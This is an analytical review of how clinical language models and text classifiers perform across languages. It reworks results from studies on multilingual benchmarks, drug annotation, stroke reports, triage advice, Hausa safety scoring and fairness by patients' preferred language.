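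Without examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o tied for first with an overall score of 44.2, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 43.8. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1 runs from 43.5 to 45.0. A model could therefore score 20 points lower on every Norwegian task and still have an overall score within that interval.

Averaging within each language first, and then over the nine languages, would give Norwegian the same weight as English. But a single Norwegian task would then count as much as about 12 English ones, so one unusual task or badly labelled dataset could change the ranking.

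Wu and colleagues report substantial differences in performance between languages. Some of these differences would appear even if a model were equally good in every language, because the mix of tasks varies. Suppose a model scores 70 on every classification task and 30 on every term-finding task, whatever the language. Its average would be 30 in a language with three term-finding tasks, but 57 in a language with two classification tasks and one term-finding task. In BRIDGE, the six languages with the fewest tasks have at most five each, so none of them can cover all eight task types.

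The small number of tasks also makes the language scores imprecise, and adding more test texts to each task wouldn't fix this. If scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of three tasks has a standard error of about 12 points. Someone who had found three other Norwegian datasets could easily have reached a different conclusion about how well models handle Norwegian.

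The labels also come from the original datasets, some based on various forms of manual review and others on structured data in the patients' records. A short instruction leaves out many of the conventions behind these labels. Adding five randomly chosen examples to the prompt improved the scores of 51 of the 52 models, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 43.8 to 55.5. Five examples can show a model the expected answer format and which borderline cases count, but they are too few to teach it much Norwegian. Some of the low scores without examples must therefore come from unfamiliar conventions. Comparing the gaps between languages with and without examples would be a useful check, because a gap that mostly disappears when examples are added probably didn't come from poor comprehension.

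A hospital can use BRIDGE to see which models did best on a set of Norwegian tasks, which is useful if its own notes and purposes are similar. But the results don't show whether the same model would have done better if the same notes had been in English. Statistical adjustment can help with such questions only if the languages share some tasks or types of text.

### Different rules for what counts as a drug

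Comparing languages on a single task removes part of the problem. Raithel, Frei and colleagues (2025), in *Cross- & multi-lingual medication detection*, trained XLM-RoBERTa to mark drug names in German, English, French and Spanish medical texts. The model labels words rather than classifying whole texts, but it can make the same two kinds of error: false positives, where it marks an expression that the annotators didn't count as a drug, and false negatives, where it misses a drug.

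The researchers used nine datasets with annotation guidelines that they call "similar, but not identical". The last column is calculated from their counts of labels and tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks).

| Dataset | Language | Texts | What the annotators marked | Labels per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONCO150 | German | Discharge summaries of cancer patients | Drugs that fit an international classification | 20 |
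| GERNERMED | German | Machine translation of an English dataset | Drugs, except illicit drugs and alcohol | 67 |
| GGPONC 2.0 | German | Clinical guidelines | Substances, including those in food and the body | 12 |
| Ex4CDS | German | Doctors' short notes on patients' risks | Generic drug names, drug groups and active substances | 22 |
| CMED | English | Clinical notes | Names of medications | 19 |
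| Quaero | French | Titles of medical articles and drug documents | Drugs and chemicals, including enzymes | 44 |
| DEFT | French | Case reports | Drug names and generic substances | 5 |
| PharmaCoNER | Spanish | Case studies | Chemicals | 11 |
| CT-EBM-SP | Spanish | Texts about clinical trials | Drugs and chemical substances | 26 |

The two French datasets differ by a factor of nine in labels per 1,000 tokens. When the datasets are pooled by language, the differences are much smaller, with 13 in German and French, 18 in Spanish and 19 in English. A reader who saw only the pooled figures might think the four languages had comparable data.

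The pooled German figures also come mainly from clinical guidelines. Those in GGPONC supply 95% of the German tokens and 88% of the labels. A German score that pools all the labels would therefore reflect performance on guidelines more than on doctors' notes, which hospitals would usually want to process.

A system can apply the annotation rule it learned perfectly and still be marked wrong if the test annotators followed a different rule. Suppose a text mentions 100 chemicals, of which 70 are drugs. If the system learned to mark all chemicals but the annotators marked only drugs, its recall is 100% and its precision is 70%. If the system learned to mark only drugs but the annotators marked all chemicals, recall is 70% and precision is 100%. F1 is 0.82 in both cases, so separate counts of false positives and false negatives are needed to tell which rule is broader.

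Raithel and colleagues counted the two kinds of error by language and suspect that differing annotation rules explain some of the differences. The descriptions of the datasets make this plausible. For example, a system that learned from Quaero to mark enzymes could get false positives for them on DEFT. Some DEFT documents are also not fully annotated, so a correctly identified drug may count as an error there. Relabeling a sample of the apparent errors under one set of rules would show how often this happens.

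Raithel and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that give a rough idea of how much the guidelines matter. Both trained XLM-RoBERTa on English and tested it on German. Gaschi and colleagues got an F1 of 72% with datasets that shared guidelines, while Schäfer and colleagues got 69% with datasets that did not. The studies may differ in other ways, so the three-point difference does not measure the effect of the guidelines. Gaschi and colleagues also got 79% in French. Different guidelines can't explain the seven-point gap between French and German, but differences between the texts could.

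### Stroke reports with the same questions and rules

Lanz, Datseris and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries*, controlled for more of these differences. They used 1,596 hospital discharge reports for stroke patients. Clinicians filled in the same form, with 238 possible questions, for every report and followed the same written rules in every language. Most answers are yes or no, a choice from a list, or a number, so much of the task is close to classification.

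The system's encoder first looks for passages that support an answer, and a generative language model then uses them to fill in the form. If the clinicians found no supporting passage, the encoder should return nothing, and the right answer is often a default value.

Across Bulgarian, Greek, English, Polish and Romanian, the system answered 88% of questions correctly. It answered 77% of patient-specific questions correctly, and 95% of those with a default or unverifiable answer. These two groups seem to match the questions with and without a supporting passage, because weighting the two accuracies by the number of questions with and without a passage gives 88.4%, close to the reported 88%. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the system had exactly these two accuracies in every language.

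| Language | Questions answered per report | Questions with a supporting passage per report | Share of questions without one | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 106 | 51 | 52% | 86.4% |
| Romanian | 116 | 42 | 64% | 88.5% |
| English | 92 | 33 | 64% | 88.5% |
| Bulgarian | 119 | 41 | 66% | 88.8% |
| Polish | 130 | 41 | 69% | 89.4% |

Greek would come last, three points behind Polish, even though the system's accuracy on each kind of question was the same in every language. The Greek reports contain answers to more of the questions, and those questions are harder to get right. A fair comparison would give each language's accuracy separately for questions with and without an answer in the report.

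The effect is larger in the first stage. The scoring gives full credit for returning nothing when there is no supporting passage, so a program that always returned nothing would score 52% in Greek and 69% in Polish. The encoder's average F1 of 85% includes credit for these empty answers.

Lanz and colleagues conclude that reporting practices and data characteristics influence performance more than language does. Their best evidence is the difference between the two stages. When the second model received the correct passages, it chose the right answer 95% of the time, and its performance was stable across languages. Most errors therefore come from failing to find the right passages in reports that average more than 2,000 words. Differences between the reports could affect this search. Polish reports are the longest and English reports the shortest, while Bulgarian reports have fewer lines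 and paragraphs than most.

But the second stage is an easy test of Greek. The supporting text for a question averages about four words, and a model may need little Greek to copy a date or a blood pressure reading. Finding that text in a long report takes more knowledge of the language, so some first-stage errors could still come from difficulty with Greek.

The study also used 27 Spanish reports, but only for testing. The reports have no paragraph structure, and 72% of their questions have no supporting passage, the highest share of any language. A system trained on the other languages is therefore tested on a new language, a new layout and a new mix of questions at once.

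The annotators may have applied the shared rules differently. Only one clinician labelled each report, and the clinicians came from different countries. In a check on ten reports, pairs of annotators gave the same answer to 92% of the 443 questions that both had answered. For another 139 questions, only one of the pair gave an answer, because they disagreed about whether the question was relevant. Counting those as disagreements lowers the agreement to 70%. If clinicians in one country tend to leave more questions blank, that habit will look like a difference between languages.

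Reports from several hospitals in each language would make the conclusion easier to test. If Greek hospitals differed from one another as much as they differed from Polish ones, reporting practice would be the better explanation. A hospital where the same doctors write in two languages would provide a stricter test, since report layout and staff habits would mostly stay the same.

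## The same patient described in different languages

In a paired design, evaluators use a parallel test set to compare a system's answers patient by patient as well as its overall scores.

### Counting changed answers

When a case is presented in a different language, a system can change a correct answer to a wrong one (a loss), a wrong answer to the correct one (a correction), or one wrong answer to another. The change in accuracy is the number of corrections minus the number of losses, divided by the number of cases. The number of changed answers is the sum of all three kinds of change. Accuracy can therefore stay the same even when many answers change, because corrections offset losses.

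*Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (Gabriel and Yusuf, 2026), an audit of two models in Nigeria, shows how far the two measures can diverge. Gabriel and Yusuf wrote 20 short cases in standard English, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba-inflected English, and the models had to classify each as COVID-19, another pneumonia or no disease. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model from July 2024, and NatLAS, a Nigerian model from September 2025.

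| Model | Language | Correct, out of 20 | Diagnoses changed from standard English | Correct diagnoses lost | Wrong diagnoses corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard English | 16 (80%) | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pidgin | 13 (65%) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yoruba-inflected English | 12 (60%) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| NatLAS | Standard English | 17 (85%) | – | – | – |
| NatLAS | Pidgin | 11 (55%) | 10 | 7 or 8 | 1 or 2 |
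| NatLAS | Yoruba-inflected English | 15 (75%) | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the other figures. In Yoruba-inflected English, for example, NatLAS changed eight diagnoses but got only two fewer right. It had made only three mistakes in standard English, so it must have corrected all three and changed five correct diagnoses to incorrect ones.

With Yoruba-inflected English, Llama's accuracy fell by 20 points and NatLAS's by only 10, yet NatLAS's diagnosis changed for twice as many patients. A clinic that looked only at accuracy would think NatLAS was the more stable model.

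In Pidgin, NatLAS was no more accurate than a program that always answered "COVID-19", which would be right about 11 of the 20 cases. A confusion matrix would show whether NatLAS was mostly giving that answer. Gabriel and Yusuf suggest that NatLAS learned formal written Pidgin, not the Pidgin people speak in clinics. But they list NatLAS's languages as Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English, so it may have had little training in Pidgin. With only 20 cases, the size of each drop is very uncertain.

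A model's labels can also agree across languages because it gives almost every case the same label. In *HerHealthEval*, Albattra, Bahgat and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, on 540 matched descriptions of women's health concerns in each of English, French and Arabic. After further training in all three languages, one version gave the same risk label in French and Arabic 99.1% of the time. It labelled almost everything "routine", including about 173 of the 174 cases in each language that should have gone to a doctor. Its accuracy in French fell only from 68.5% to 64.6%, because most of the cases were routine.

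The training labels were at fault. The team had produced them by searching for English keywords, even in the French and Arabic text, so most examples in those languages were labeled routine. When the team took the labels from the English originals instead, the share of missed cases fell to 57% in French and 56% in Arabic. Those rates are still poor, although the test labels also come from a keyword rule and not from clinicians.

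*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) reports the share of correct English answers that stay correct in the other language, so mistakes shared by both languages don't raise the score. In Yoruba-inflected English, the share is 71% for NatLAS (12 of 17) and 75% for Llama (12 of 16). This measure leaves out answers that are wrong in English but right in the other language, so evaluators still need the count of changed answers.

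### Emergency advice in six languages

*Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) gives the clearest example of advice that changes with the language. It describes an imaginary 38-year-old with a two-week headache that painkillers don't relieve, worsening vision, morning nausea and occasional spots before the eyes. These symptoms could come from a tension headache or from dangerous pressure inside the skull. Wong deliberately chose an ambiguous case so that context could change the decision.

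Wong gave Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, the description 30 times in each of six languages. The model had to rate the severity from 1 to 10 and recommend the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care. Wong then repeated the test with an added sentence, in the same language as the message, saying that the patient was in the United States.

| Language | Average severity, no location | Emergency room advised, no location | Emergency room advised, patient in the US |
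|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.7 | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 8.0 | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 8.0 | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 7.8 | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 8.0 | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 8.0 | 0% | 47% |

When no location was given, the model never recommended the emergency room in Hindi or Japanese, although it rated the case slightly more severe in those languages than in English. Thirty runs are too few to tell whether the results in Spanish or Chinese differ from those in the other languages.

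Two English runs would give different advice about 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), while an English run and a Japanese run would differ only 30% of the time. Someone who ran each language once and counted changed answers could easily conclude that language made no difference. Only repeated runs would show that the Japanese speaker never gets the emergency advice that the English speaker sometimes gets.

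Wong's explanation is that the model infers a country from the language, then follows that country's habits for seeking care. In Japan, for example, people usually go to a clinic first. Two further tests support this. When Wong told the model that an English-speaking patient was in Tokyo, the emergency rate fell from 30% to 7%, and when the patient was in Mumbai, it fell to zero. These rates are close to those for descriptions written in Japanese and Hindi.

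The US results imply that language must also affect the advice in some way other than by suggesting a country. Otherwise, naming the country should have brought the six languages together, but the range widened from 30 points to 57, and English went from joint highest to lowest. Perhaps a message in Chinese from someone in the United States suggests a visitor without a regular doctor, who would have to use an emergency room. Wong didn't test this. Another useful check would be to say that the Japanese-speaking patient is in Japan, which shouldn't change the advice if the model already infers this from the language.

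To check whether the model had understood the Japanese, Wong had it translate the message into English and then assess the translation. The model recommended the emergency room in 37% of runs, close to the rate for the original English. The Japanese message therefore contained the necessary information, and the model could extract it. This doesn't quite prove that the model used the information equally well when it assessed the Japanese directly, but its explanations described the same possible dangers in every language. They never mentioned location, so a doctor who read them would see no sign that the language had affected the advice.

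Wong recommends telling the model which country the patient is in. For a Hindi speaker in San Francisco, this would raise the chance of getting emergency advice from zero to 73%. But an English speaker there with the same symptoms would have a 40% chance, so a service that told the model the country would still need to test each language. The results come from one model and one set of symptoms, and no native speakers or clinicians checked the wording independently.

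### Advice that depends on the country

Wong considers the Japanese advice appropriate for someone in Tokyo and a failure for someone who has moved abroad. But no clinicians from either country assessed the case, so the study can't establish how often emergency advice would be right in either place.

The results are hard to interpret partly because the labels combine how soon a patient needs care with where they should get it. Pressure inside the skull is equally dangerous in Tokyo and San Francisco, but the best place to get an urgent scan may differ. "Doctor's appointment" could mean a well-equipped clinic this afternoon or a family doctor in three weeks. Wong also asked the model for an urgency label, but the paper reports only severity and the recommended action. Separate results for urgency would help show whether the advice in Japanese was really less cautious.

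Researchers disagree about whether medical answers should change with the language, as Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) describe in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*. Most multilingual medical tests use translated questions with the original answers and treat any difference between languages as an error. Other researchers point out that correct advice can vary. For example, US guidelines assess the risk of fractures from osteoporosis with a tool that has about 10 variables, while those in German-speaking countries use one with more than 50. Bui and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which a benchmark marked down dietary advice for Indian women because the advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States.

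A survey of 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States found no consensus on whether the answer should depend on the language. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany thought it should not, compared with 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States. Anthropologists in all three countries strongly favoured adapting the answer. The survey forced a choice between two broad positions and didn't include patients, so it can't settle which approach serves patients better.

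However, both sides have reason to object to a system that guesses the country from the language. Bui and colleagues note that a question in Spanish may come from Madrid, rural Mexico or Buenos Aires. A hospital or a national helpline knows where its patients are, so it can treat a label change caused only by language as an error. A chatbot without this information should ask for it, as Wong also suggests.

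Local healthcare habits are a weaker justification for differences between languages when the assessment of the illness itself changes. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models rated depression as more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist when they read the same information in English instead of Chinese. Earlier research had found a similar difference between people, so the models may have learned it from what people write. Even if they did, the Chinese assessment would be no safer for someone who is seriously depressed.

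### Hausa answers and disagreement about harm

Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, used Nigerian national treatment guidelines to judge answers to 12 matched questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, asked in English and Hausa. One question came from a tuberculosis patient who felt well after two months and wanted to stop a six-month treatment. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored each answer 2 if it was correct, 1 if partly correct, 0 if wrong, missing or unintelligible, and −1 if harmful.

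Five of the models were small enough to run on a local computer: Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and BioMistral, all from 2024, and MedGemma 4B from 2025. The sixth was a larger Gemini model, whose version the paper doesn't give. The local models' average score fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa, while Gemini's fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the small models, not in Hausa or the medical questions.

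That conclusion rests on very few Gemini answers, because the researchers excluded several failed requests. Five local models each answered 12 questions in two languages, which accounts for 120 of the 128 responses and leaves eight for Gemini. The published averages fit exactly if all eight are about tuberculosis, with four in each language. The scores would then break down as follows.

| Models and disease | English | Hausa |
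|---|---|---|
| Local models, malaria | 1.25 | 0.15 |
| Local models, sickle cell disease | 1.85 | −0.30 |
| Local models, tuberculosis | 1.60 | 0.05 |
| Gemini, tuberculosis | 2.00 | 1.75 |

Gemini did far better than the local models on the same tuberculosis questions, so the conclusion holds for tuberculosis. The study seems to have no Gemini results for malaria or sickle cell disease.

The local models also failed in different ways. MedGemma returned nothing for most Hausa questions, and Llama answered a substantial minority of them in Swahili, an unrelated language. Qwen and Llama gave many of the harmful answers. An average score combines these failures, even though a patient can see that a blank reply is useless but may act on a fluent, wrong answer.

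The raters had particular trouble agreeing on which answers were harmful. They gave the same verdict on 82.8% of the responses, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.22. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The following counts reproduce both published figures, though the real ones could differ slightly.

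| | Second rater: harmful | Second rater: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: harmful | 4 | 22 |
| First rater: not harmful | 0 | 102 |

The first rater called 20.3% of the responses harmful and the second 3.1%. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would have said "harmful" for 0.6% of responses and "not harmful" for 77.2%, so they would have agreed 77.8% of the time. They actually agreed 82.8% of the time, only 5 points more out of a possible 22, which gives a kappa of 0.22. If each rater had called half the responses harmful, the same agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.66.

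Gabriel and colleagues attribute the low kappa to this class imbalance, but the raters also disagreed about which responses were harmful. In the table, they agree on only 4 of the 26 responses that at least one of them called harmful. Overall agreement is high because many responses were plainly harmless, just as a classifier's accuracy can be high because it does well on a common class.

Nearly all the disputed responses were garbled or evasive answers to emergencies. One rater counted an answer as harmful if it failed to tell someone to get urgent help, while the other looked only for harmful content. The team then adopted the first definition for emergencies and excluded garbled answers to other questions. This reduced the share of harmful Hausa answers from the local models from 38% to 25%. The English share was 5% before the change. The definition of harm greatly affected the result,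 but the local models did much worse in Hausa under either definition.

### Models with little or no gap

Two studies from May 2026 each compared English with one other language and found that some models did about equally well in both. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) wrote 180 cases in French and translated them into English. Two doctors scored each model's diagnosis and reasoning out of 18. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026) used 30 cases in Polish and English and a 24-point scale.

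| Model | Released | Compared with English | English advantage, in points (95% confidence interval) | Share of maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2025 | French | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.27) | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | French | 0.37 (0.10 to 0.64) | 2.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | French | 0.49 (0.25 to 0.73) | 2.7% |
| BioMistral 7B | 2024 | French | 0.78 (0.28 to 1.28) | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | French | 0.91 (0.66 to 1.17) | 5.1% |
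| GPT-5 | 2025 | Polish | −0.02 (−2.06 to 2.03) | −0.1% |
| Bielik 11B | 2024 | Polish | 0.35 (−1.70 to 2.40) | 1.5% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 2024 | Polish | 2.78 (0.74 to 4.83) | 11.6% |
| Meditron3 70B | 2024 | Polish | 4.57 (2.52 to 6.61) | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | Polish | 4.97 (2.92 to 7.01) | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2024 | Polish | 6.73 (4.69 to 8.78) | 28.0% |

In each study, a strong model from 2025 had the smallest gap. But a small gap doesn't always mean good performance. Bielik, a model built for Polish, scored about 11 out of 24 in both languages, compared with 19 for GPT-5.

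The o3 result is also less informative than it looks, because the model's median score was the maximum of 18 in both languages. Harder cases might have revealed a difference. On the 14 cases that called for ruling out diagnoses step by step, o3 scored 0.89 points higher in English.

Total scores can hide differences in the decisions that matter most. GPT-5 had the same average total in Polish and English, but it was right about whether the patient needed hospital care in 86.7% of Polish cases and 93.1% of English ones. The difference is about two patients, so it could be due to chance. Meditron3 had a much higher total in English, but it made the hospital decision correctly more often in Polish (83.3% against 76.7%).

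*Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (2025), an earlier and much larger test with 4,917 cases, also found similar results across ten languages. The researchers generated the case descriptions from structured data, so they are probably more uniform than what patients or doctors write.

Other tasks show much larger gaps. The May 2026 preprint *Language-dependent diagnostic safety of medical AI systems* compared models in English, Chinese, Malay, Thai and Persian and found that performance fell from high-resource to low-resource languages in all four tasks.

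| Task and measure | Higher-resource result | Lower-resource result |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations, HealthBench score | 0.374 | 0.318 |
| Radiology reports, macro-F1 | 0.294 | 0.215 to 0.242 |
| Glaucoma diagnosis, accuracy | 50.7% | 32.7% |
| Intensive care measurements, recall | 100% | 48.5% |

The intensive care result is the most worrying, because a model that misses half the measurements has little basis for predicting whether a patient will need a breathing tube again. The radiology pattern suggests that the models left out some abnormalities. The glaucoma figures are harder to interpret without knowing the mix of classes, because guessing would score about 50% on a balanced yes-or-no question. On that task, one model, Qwen3 VL 235B from September 2025, showed no steady decline from high-resource to low-resource languages.

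In the preprint's tests, translating the input into a stronger language and the answer back consistently restored performance. But in a study of 50 conversations, doctors still had to edit 98.7% of the 150 records, and they changed more when the system worked through Thai (59.0%) than through English (50.7%).

### Tests of models from 2026

The strongest recent models still perform differently across languages, though the gaps are often smaller. *HealMed*, which tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 (all from 2026), also measured how much the translations affect such comparisons. When medical experts revised the machine translations, accuracy on fixed-answer questions rose or fell by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. Shifts of that size could create or hide the small gaps that the best models showed between better-resourced and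 less-resourced languages.

*Guideline Concordance of Antibiotic Recommendations From Large Language Models in Dentistry* (Alkhanishvili, Gogilashvili and colleagues, 2026) took more care with translation than most studies. Professionals translated 20 cases from English into Georgian, and seven practising dentists checked the wording. On 10 and 11 September 2026, the team put the cases to the free versions of Claude (Sonnet 5), Gemini (3.6 Flash) and ChatGPT, which identified its model as GPT-5.6 Luna, and collected 60 pairs of answers.

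| | Georgian answer correct | Georgian answer not correct |
|---|---|---|
| English answer correct | 45 | 12 |
| English answer not correct | 1 | 2 |

The totals are 57 correct answers in English (95%) and 46 in Georgian (77%). The paper describes 47 pairs as correct in both languages, but its totals and list of errors show that 45 were correct in both and two were wrong in both.

The exact McNemar test checks whether such a difference could be due to chance. It uses only the 13 pairs with different results in the two languages and excludes the 47 with the same result. If language made no difference, each of the 13 would be equally likely to favour English or Georgian. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 1, in either direction, would then be 2 × (1 + 13) / 2¹³, or about 0.003.

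The model correctly decided whether to start an antibiotic in all 360 responses over three runs, regardless of language. The gap was in the choice of drug. When a case needed an antibiotic, the first choice was acceptable in all 30 English answers but only 21 of the 30 Georgian ones. In eight of the other nine, the model chose co-amoxiclav, which acts on a broader range of bacteria than the guidance recommended.

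Whether those nine answers are errors depends partly on the standard used to judge them. The team found no Georgian guideline for dental antibiotics and relied mainly on Scottish guidance. If all nine drug choices, with their doses and durations, counted as acceptable, the score would be 57 to 54, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The scoring rules also affected how well the raters agreed. At first, they agreed on 85.9% of the drug choices, with a kappa of only 0.36. Eight of their 12 disagreements arose because one rater marked the question "not applicable" in a case where any plausible drug was acceptable. After the team clarified the rules and the raters rescored the first-run answers, agreement rose to 98.3% and kappa to 0.93.

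## English notes about patients who prefer another language

A hospital may keep all its notes in English even though many of its patients prefer to speak Spanish, Cantonese or Tamil. Splitting a classifier's results by the language of the notes would then put all the patients in one group. To compare patients who prefer another language with those who prefer English, an evaluator needs each patient's preferred language, which usually comes from a field in the hospital's records.

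The notes are a poor substitute for that field. *Inclusion of Language Preference in Clinical One-Liners* (Linares, Novoa-Laurentiev and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,336 Boston hospital admissions of patients who preferred a language other than English. The one-sentence patient summary in the admission note mentioned the preferred language in only 21% of admissions. About a quarter of the notes mentioned the use of an interpreter.

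### How the notes come to differ

A classifier can't find a symptom that nobody wrote down. *Lost in translation?* (Müller, Schröder and colleagues, 2023) compared ambulance records for children with and without a language barrier in northern Germany. The records were in German, but symptoms could also go unrecorded in English notes.

| Information in the record | Language barrier (45 children) | German-speaking (1,365 children) |
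|---|---|---|
| Existing medical conditions | 31% | 50% |
| Events before the emergency | 69% | 95% |
| Current medication | 24% | 35% |
| None of the three | 20% | 3% |

The difference in medication could be due to chance. The other two remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and level of consciousness.

Whether an evaluation detects this problem depends on where its labels come from. Suppose 100 English speakers and 100 patients who prefer another language have chest pain, and doctors record it for 95 of the English speakers and 75 of the others. A classifier that recognises 90% of the recorded cases finds about 86 among the English speakers and 68 among the others. If the labels come from interviews with the patients, recall differs by 18 points. If annotators label the cases from the notes alone, recall is 90% in both groups, because the unrecorded cases count as negative.

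Doctors don't always take a less complete history when there is a language barrier. Litzau, Turner and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining History with a Language Barrier in the Emergency Department*, had medical students watch doctors see 753 patients with chest or abdominal pain. The doctors covered 60% of the items on a checklist with Spanish speakers and 57% with English speakers. The hospital may have had unusually good interpreters, and the students recorded what the doctors asked, not what they later wrote in their notes.

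Patients who need an interpreter may also have less text in their records. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the notes already on file when patients arrived at two emergency departments. Patients who needed an interpreter had a median of 69 notes and 11,658 words, compared with 188 notes and 29,194 words for everyone else. The gap comes from the number of notes rather than their length, which works out to roughly 170 words per note for patients who needed an interpreter and 155 for the others. The comparison doesn't adjust for age or for how long the patients had used the health system. A classifier that reads one note at a time might be unaffected, but one that searches the whole record for earlier diagnoses would have much less text to search.

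Emergency discharge instructions can differ too. In *Unveiling the gaps*, they included the diagnosis for 88% of English speakers and 77% of patients who preferred another language. A classifier that used them to sort visits would lack the diagnosis nearly twice as often for the second group.

Software that writes notes from recorded conversations adds another source of error. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, acted out five consultations in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreting mistakes. Two commercial products, tested in August 2025, carried 11 and 12 of the mistakes into their notes, including 8 and 10 of the 10 mistakes in interpreting what the patient said.

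In one scene, the doctor asked about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no, and both products wrote that the patient had neither. A classifier looking for internal bleeding would treat that note as evidence against it. Counting the symptoms in each note wouldn't expose the error, because the note looks complete.

### *Hurtful Words*

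*Hurtful Words* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) was an early test of whether classifiers that read English notes work equally well for different patients. It used MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive care records from a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The researchers trained a clinical version of BERT, an encoder far weaker than current language models, on the notes and built classifiers for 57 yes-or-no tasks. One task was to predict death in hospital. The other 56 were to identify 25 groups of diseases and three broader categories, once from all of a patient's notes and once from the first note alone. The disease labels came from billing codes.

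About 84% of the patients spoke English. The researchers combined all other languages into one group because each had few patients, and left out patients whose language was unknown. For each task, they compared recall, specificity (recall for patients without the condition) and the share of patients flagged. The table shows the number of tasks with a statistically significant gap. For ethnicity and insurance, the comparison is with whichever other group differed most.

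| Comparison | Recall gaps | Gaps in share flagged | Specificity gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 13 (8 higher for men) | 25 (9 higher for men) | 20 (16 higher for men) |
| White patients and others | 4 (3 higher for White patients) | 22 (18 higher for White patients) | 12 (2 higher for White patients) |
| Medicare patients and others | 33 (28 higher for Medicare) | 51 (47 higher for Medicare) | 48 (3 higher for Medicare) |
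| English speakers and others | 7 (2 higher for English speakers) | 17 (2 higher for English speakers) | 9 (8 higher for English speakers) |

Recall gaps mostly favoured the majority group for gender, ethnicity and insurance, but not for language. The classifiers flagged patients who spoke other languages more often, which tends to catch more true cases but also raise more false alarms, so the recall gaps don't show that the classifiers worked better for these patients. The classifiers also flagged White patients and patients on Medicare (the US public insurance mainly for people over 65) more often, with the same trade-off, but these were the majority groups. Only the gender gaps tended to favour the same group on both recall and specificity.

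Each classifier used one threshold for everyone, so a group with higher predicted risk would have more patients above the threshold. Patients who spoke other languages may have been older or sicker. In *Quality of Serious Illness Communication with Hospitalized Limited English Proficient Patients*, a study of a different group of patients, those with limited English were 68 years old on average, compared with 63 for the others. Further tests are needed to distinguish such differences from a fault in the model.

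The recall result is also fragile. With 57 tests at the usual 5% level, about three would be significant by chance even if there were no real differences. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. Only one recall gap between the language groups remained significant, and it favoured English speakers. In 14 tasks, however, the classifiers still flagged a significantly larger share of the patients who spoke other languages.

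The correction shouldn't be able to add significant results, yet the number of recall gaps for Medicare rose from 33 to 35. Either the two analyses differed in some other way or one of the counts is wrong. The language figures don't have this contradiction.

The fact that only one gap remained also does not show that recall was nearly equal. If the test set held 15% of the records, it would have at most about 720 from patients who spoke other languages. Only about 50 of those would involve a condition as common as shock, which affected 7% of patients. With recall around 70%, the gap would have to reach about 14 points to be significant. Combining the languages could also hide low recall for Russian speakers if recall for Spanish speakers was high.

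Billing codes can also hide failures. If a doctor missed a disease because of a poor history, the record would probably have no code for it. A classifier that also missed the disease would score a true negative, so the recall figures cover only conditions that the hospital recognised and coded.

Zhang and colleagues also tried training the encoder to discard information about the patient's language, but this didn't make the model's recall more equal. Before correction, there were seven recall gaps with or without this training. After correction, the training raised the number from one to five, and three of the five favoured English speakers.

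### Later evidence

Few later studies seem to have compared text classifiers by the patient's language. *MIMIC-IF* (2021), which used newer data from the same hospital, reviewed earlier fairness research and cited only one study that had split its results by language. Its own analysis covered ethnicity, gender, marital status, age and insurance.

There is more evidence on predicting deaths. *Comparison between machine learning methods for mortality prediction for sepsis patients* tested sixteen classifiers and found significant drops in performance for Spanish speakers. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, from March 2026, examined a severity score based on how well a patient's organs are working. The probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor was 0.77 among English speakers and 0.73 among other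 patients, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.01 to 0.07.

The severity score doesn't use the text of the notes, so a gap between language groups can arise without any difference in what doctors write. An evaluator who finds a gap in a text classifier could compute a score like this for the same patients. If the score shows a similar gap, the notes may not be the main cause.

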